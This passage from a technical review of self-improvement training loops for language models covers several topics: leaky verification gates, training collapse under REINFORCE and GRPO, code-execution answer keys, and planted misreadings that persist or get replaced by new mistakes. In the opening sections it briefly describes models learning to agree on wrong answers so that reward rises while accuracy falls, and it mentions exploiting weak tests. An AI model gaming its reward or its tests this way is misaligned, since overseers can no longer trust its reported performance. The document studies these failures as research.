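Pu and colleagues then made the gate leak by admitting a fixed share of the programs that had failed the check. In these runs, both roles relied on the model's own answers. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test programs barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% with a 20% leak and 0.4% with a 40% leak. This failure did not show in the average over several kinds of task, which was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

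Leaks introduced later in training may do more damage. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Pu and colleagues seem to have run each setting only once, so part of the difference may be variation between runs.

They also found that, without the gate, a solver trained on self-agreement collapsed sooner when the task writer was judged by Python's output than when it was judged by its own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain it by saying that a task writer judged by real outputs produces clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver quickly learns to agree. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which conflicts with this explanation.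 Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the twin the run with the better-informed task writer finished higher, at 38% against 18%. The faster collapse is worth testing again, but the evidence for a general rule is weak so far.

### Collapse under a real grader

A self-improvement loop can collapse even when its grader is reliable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with a grader that ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. In a single long run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Such a grader's tests may miss some mistakes, but that can't explain the fall, because the model's score from the grader would have stayed high if it had learned to exploit weak tests.

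That run used REINFORCE, a simple method that doesn't rescale rewards within each group. Lin also tried penalising the model for moving away from a reference version, a standard way to keep training stable, but it didn't help. At the end of three successive 50-step stages, 6%, 75% and 22% of the unpenalised model's programs were correct, compared with 7%, 10% and 8% for the model with a constant penalty. Each stage used the model from the end of the previous stage as its reference, so the penalty probably kept the model close to a version that had already deteriorated.

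Lin tested whether replacing REINFORCE with GRPO would prevent the collapse, running ten 20-step stages with each method. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Share of programs correct | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best point within a stage | 34.3% | 36.9% |
| End of a stage | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| After all ten stages | 11.8% | 20.7% |

GRPO finished higher than REINFORCE because more of its progress carried over from one stage to the next. Within a stage, the average drop from the best reading to the last was almost the same, 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Some of that drop comes from measurement noise, since the best of 20 noisy readings will usually be higher than the last even if the model hasn't changed. With the smaller 3B model, GRPO reached only 6.8%.

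Stopping each stage soon after the point where the previous one peaked raised REINFORCE's final result to 22.2%. The same rule gave 17.0% with GRPO, because one of three runs fell to zero in its last stage.

The untrained 7B model scored 25.0%, so both methods lowered its score on this measure. The size of the drop is uncertain, because after five REINFORCE stages, models of this size averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems but 41.5% on another. An untrained 32B model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets. The long run's fall to nearly zero is harder to dismiss, although it happened in only one run.

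Lin thinks continued training narrows the model to a few brittle ways of writing programs. That is plausible, but these experiments measured only the share of correct programs, not their variety. Other work has found such narrowing when rewards are reliable. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently report a rapid loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are.

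Small changes in how the training update is calculated can determine whether a loop collapses, even when the source of the reward stays the same. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examined a fixed bonus for rare answers in training that rewards self-agreement. The bonus prevented collapse when researchers added it before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not when they added it afterwards. This is probably because near-unanimous groups have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges a bonus that has already been added.

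Poor verification is therefore one cause of collapse, and the training method is another. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also conclude from Lin's results that a model can get worse without any fault in the reward. The two causes look different during training. When a model learns to agree on wrong answers, its reward rises as its accuracy falls, and the problem shows up only when its answers are checked against trusted ones. In Lin's long training run, the grader's own score fell, so the collapse was visible at once, but a more accurate grader would not have stopped it.

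## Which mistakes a loop can remove when it grades by running code

A self-improvement loop can avoid collapse without fixing a particular mistake. Grading by running code looks like a good safeguard, because a program runs the same way whatever the model believes. Chauhan and colleagues tested this safeguard in the study that planted the "at most n" misreading. They chose mistakes whose correct answers they knew, ran the same loop with different answer keys (whatever the loop treats as the right answer to a task), and measured which mistakes went away.

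### The loop and its four mistakes

The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both writes the tasks and solves them. In each round, it receives 3,000 requests for tasks, about 30% of them on topics that involve the mistakes under study. The loop gives each usable task an answer key, and the model then answers the task eight times, reasoning briefly before it answers. If some but not all of the eight answers match the key, the model trains on the ones that match.

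Every task asks for the output of a program. The researchers did not ask the model to write code, because a program that calls Python's `round` function works even if the model is wrong about how `round` behaves, so the mistake would never show.

The researchers ran separate experiments on two kinds of mistake. The first kind came from the untrained model, which already got Python's rounding and division rules wrong. The second kind consisted of two misreadings of task descriptions that the researchers planted by fine-tuning, heavily in one version of the model and lightly in another.

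| Mistake | Example | Mistaken answer | Correct answer | How often the model made it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves round away from zero | `round(54.5)` | 55 | 54, the even neighbour | 61% |
| Whole-number division drops the fraction | `-7 // 2` | −3 | −4, because Python rounds down | 41% |
| "At most n" means "below n" | 3, 5, 5, 8 with n = 5 | 1 | 3 | 92% (heavy) or 75% (light) |
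| "The k-th smallest" counts from zero | 3, 5, 8 with k = 1 | 5 | 3 | 99% to 100% |

In the Python tasks, the solver receives the program. In the other tasks, it receives only a one-sentence description and an input, so it has to infer what the description means.

### Three conditions for a direct correction

The loop can correct a mistake directly only if, on some training task, the mistake leads to a wrong answer, the key contains the correct answer, and the solver matches the key in one to seven of its eight attempts. Chauhan and colleagues call this range the pass band.

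Suppose the model writes the task "count the values in the list that are at most n" and chooses the list 3, 5, 5, 8 with n = 5. Because the list contains n, misreading "at most" as "less than" gives 1 instead of 3, so the task meets the first condition. If the model's own program uses `x < n`, running it gives a key of 1, and the task fails the second condition. A program with `x <= n` gives the correct key, 3. The outcome then depends on the solver's eight attempts.

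| The eight attempts | With the wrong key, 1 | With the correct key, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1 | Dropped, because all match | Dropped, because none match |
| Six say 1 and two say 3 | The model trains on 1 | The model trains on 3 |
| All say 3 | Dropped, because none match | Dropped, because all match |

Other loops, such as Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) and those that use GRPO, also rely on tasks that the solver only sometimes solves correctly.

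Mistakes can also become less common without being corrected directly. The rate of the rounding mistake fell from 61% to 37% in one control run that never trained on a task involving it, but only from 62% to 56% in a second run. Counting the tasks that meet the conditions therefore shows whether the loop can correct a mistake directly, but not whether the mistake will go away.

### Whose program supplies the key

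The researchers compared two answer keys for the planted misreadings. The first was the output of the program that the model had written along with the description. For the second, a copy of the model from before the planting wrote its own program from the same description, and the loop ran that program on the same input. The researchers also ran a control loop that trained only on unrelated tasks.

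The next table gives the truth rate for "at most n" after three rounds. The truth rate is the share of sampled answers that are correct when the list contains n.

| Run | Before the loop | Key from the model's own program | Unrelated tasks only | Key from the model without the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy planting, first run | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Heavy planting, second run | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
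| Light planting, first run | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Light planting, second run | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Running the model's own program never raised the truth rate above 3%. The researchers checked three rounds, and the key was the count of values below n on all 1,302 tasks they could check. As they acknowledge, this result was almost guaranteed, because the planting had taught the model to write `x < n`. The same problem occurs in testing when a model sees faulty code and writes tests that repeat its faults. The data gate that Pu and colleagues used wouldn't help, since a program with this mistake runs without errors and always gives the same output.

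The control runs show why a study should count correct answers as well as the original mistake. After light planting, the rate of the misreading fell from 75% to 61% in one control run and 71% in the other. But the model gave other wrong answers instead, and its truth rate stayed at 4%.

With the better key, progress started slowly and then sped up. In the first run with heavy planting, 9 tasks about "at most n" passed the filter in the first round, 38 in the second and 76 in the third. The truth rate after those rounds was 3%, 16% and 58%, and it reached 88% after six rounds. Once the model sometimes gives the correct answer, more tasks fall within the pass band, and training on them makes correct answers more common. The size of the first batch predicted later improvement poorly, since this run started with the fewest such tasks and improved the most.

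### A mistake the model almost always makes

A correct key reduced the other planted misreading, counting from zero, much less. At the start of the same run, the key was correct on 395 of the 428 tasks the researchers could check, but only one task about the k-th smallest value entered training. Over six rounds, 73 such tasks did, and the model's rate of counting from zero fell only from 100% to 96%.

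The pass band explains most of this. If a solver answers a task correctly 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts matches a correct key is about 22%. At 0.1%, the chance is below 1%. A model that makes a mistake on nearly every attempt therefore gets almost no chance to train on the correction.

The misreading weakened in one run. After training on eight tasks about the k-th smallest value, two with wrong keys, the model counted from zero 90% of the time, and a round later 61% of the time. In a nearly identical run, the rate was still 98% after four rounds. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why the two runs differed.

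Sudden changes like this also happen when models learn mathematics. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that a model can fail a problem for many training steps and then abruptly start to solve it. Early in its failed attempts, the model was more uncertain on problems it would soon solve than on problems it kept failing. If the same is true of misreadings, those the model is nearly certain of should be among the last to change.

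More training alone may not be enough for a model to solve problems it consistently fails. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 mathematics problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning with trusted answers, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of those 147 problems. But when the untrained model saw the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 34%.

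Zhu and Han then trained the model on 128 of these problems and gradually withdrew the hints. On 22 similar problems it had not trained on, 31.8% of its attempts without hints were correct, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training on all 2,000 problems. Chauhan and colleagues suggest hints for persistent misreadings but did not try them. A hint would have to come from someone who reads the task correctly, so it would add outside information, as a better key does.

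### Mistakes about Python itself

For mistakes about Python, running the model's own program gives a reliable answer key, because the correct answer is whatever the program does. The researchers also tried using the output the model predicted when it wrote the program as the key, either unchecked or only when it matched Python's actual output. The table shows how often the model made each mistake after three rounds, in two runs.

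| Answer key | Rounding mistake | Division mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Python's output | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| The model's prediction, if Python agrees | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| The model's prediction, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Python's output, on unrelated tasks only | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Using Python's output sharply reduced both mistakes in both runs. Using the model's unchecked predictions gave mixed results, probably because the model was inconsistent. In the first round, the model predicted correctly on 22 of the 60 tasks involving the rounding mistake, repeated the mistake on 14 and was wrong in some other way on 24.

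The supply of useful tasks shrank as training went on. In one run that used Python's output as the key, tasks involving the rounding mistake fell from 60 in the first round to 20 in the third, and tasks involving the division mistake fell from 128 to 24. A loop can therefore stop meeting the first condition while its key is still correct.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, saw similar narrowing in loops that write mathematics questions, mostly between the first and second rounds. When they blocked a random quarter of the task writer's vocabulary in each batch to force more variety, the average score of an 8B solver rose from 39.4% to 43.8%, but that of a 4B solver fell from 38.3% to 36.5%.

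### A new mistake in place of the old one

As the models learned to include n, they also began to count a value above n when the list didn't contain n. Chauhan and colleagues call such a substitute a replacement rule. Under the simplest form of the rule, the model counts everything up to and including the first value that is n or larger.

| List, with n = 5 | Correct count | Count of values below n | Count under the replacement rule |
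|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the run that reached 88%, the model's answers on lists without n were too high 46% of the time, up from 7%. The share was 86% when such a list contained n + 1 and zero when every value was below n, so the model had not simply learned to add one. In the other three runs, 18% to 24% of answers on lists without n were too high after three rounds. The share stayed at or below 7% in the loops that used the model's own program as the key or trained only on unrelated tasks.

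Testing only on lists that contain n would have made the repair look nearly complete, because accuracy on those lists rose from 3% to 88%. On the 50 test lists without n, accuracy fell from 74% to 46% (from 37 correct answers to 23) when the model gave its single most likely answer. By these figures, the model became more accurate overall only if more than roughly a quarter of the lists contain n. Lists of random numbers usually contain n much less often than that, although their values also tend to be further from n, which makes the new mistake less likely.

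One possible cause is that only four of the 10,924 training tasks about "at most n" in the loops with the better key had a list without n. The replacement rule gives the correct answer whenever the list contains n, so almost nothing in training could contradict it. The planting may also have contributed, because all its examples had n in the list and the model may have learned to expect it there.

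The loop's selection method may also have helped the model learn the new rule. The loop checks only the final number, so a model that still reads "at most 9" as "below 9" can miscount and reach the correct total by luck. Among 840 training answers whose reasoning the researchers could analyse, 29% began by stating the misreading and 11% listed a value above n. Before the loop started, the heavily planted model gave only 21 correct answers on test lists containing n, and 13 of those listed a value above n. The model may therefore have learned the new mistake directly from some of the earliest corrections.

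Correct answers with faulty reasoning are common in mathematics too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26% of one model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. *FAPO* (2025) found that such answers speed up learning at first but may hold it back once the model can reason correctly.

The Python mistakes had replacement rules as well, though the evidence is less consistent. When two numbers have different signs and the division leaves a remainder, Python's remainder equals the mistaken one plus the divisor. After training with Python's output, the model often added the divisor even when there was no remainder, so it gave 9 instead of 0 for `-90 % 9`. It made this mistake in 29% to 38% of its answers, up from 10% before training. However, one control run showed some of the same effect without training on any task that involved the division mistake. In one of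 two runs, the model also began to round some halves towards zero when it should have rounded them away.

### Asking for the missing cases

If one-sided tasks cause the replacement rule, training on lists without n should weaken it. In two further runs, the researchers asked for such lists in half of the requests about "at most n". One topic, for example, was counting the items that cost at most a certain budget when no item costs exactly that amount. The model wrote 2,061 tasks that the researchers could check, but every list contained n.

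The examples used to plant the misreading explain part of this failure, because they had taught the model to put n in every list. The model without the planted misreading, given the same requests for one round, wrote lists without n in 46 of 170 tasks (27%).

But both models also tended to put the request into the task description instead of the list. Some descriptions included the assumption that no value equals n, but the list contained n anyway. Others excluded the limit from the count, which makes counting the values below n correct, so even a key writer without the misreading agrees with that count. Of the 124 tasks in which the unplanted model left the limit in the list, 31 had the first kind of clause and 36 had the second. Neither model added such clauses in response to ordinary requests about "at most n".

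Asking the unplanted model to leave n out may even have made it include n more often. When it received ordinary requests about "at most n", 79 of its 150 lists (53%) did not contain n, about twice the share when it was asked to leave n out. This comparison is only suggestive because it comes from a single round of tasks.

Chauhan and colleagues found only after the runs that some lists they had treated as lacking n contained it. They had assumed that n was absent whenever the planted and unplanted models' programs gave the same answer, but the programs also agreed when the description excluded the limit. As a result, one run trained on 51 to 83 tasks per round that rewarded counting only the values below n, even though n was in the list. The truth rates after three rounds were 14% and 10%, lower than in the other two runs with heavy planting. These runs therefore don't show whether lists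 without n would remove the replacement rule. A line of code checking each list for n would have caught the error.

### When nobody knows the mistake in advance

These experiments used one 4B model, two runs for most settings and at most six rounds. In the loops on planted misreadings, the model trained on at most 466 answers per round. Results varied a lot, and two runs with the same settings had truth rates of 58% and 28%. Planted misreadings may be more rigid than natural ones, because the model learned them from examples that were all alike.

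A more basic limitation is that the researchers knew the better key's writer did not misread "at most n", because they had planted that mistake themselves. A developer who doesn't know which mistakes a model makes can't choose a key writer this way, and another model may make the same mistakes. Even the model without the planted mistake sometimes counted from zero, which gave wrong keys for 5% to 34% of the tasks about the k-th smallest value. Chauhan and colleagues did not test a key writer from another model family, so their gains are best read as an upper limit on what an independent key can do.

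However, a loop can improve a model a great deal with an answer key based on the model's own work. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B-Base wrote planning problems, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets nutritional targets, and translated them into equations. An outside program solved the equations to produce the key. The model then tried to solve each problem from the description alone, and the loop dropped problems the model always or never got right. Its average score on six outside benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 81.6%. Another model's score rose from 13.8% to 80.8%, so part of such gains may come from learning to answer in the required form.

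The loop had no direct check that the equations matched the description. If the equations depart from the description in an unusual way, the solver's attempts will rarely match the key, and the filter will probably drop the problem. A misreading that appears in both the equations and most of the attempts would still get through. The outside program can expose some misreadings. In one diet problem, the untrained model assumed that each food could be used only once, which made the targets impossible to meet, so the program found no solution. But reading "at most n" as "below n" usually gives an ordinary answer, and the loop would not flag it.
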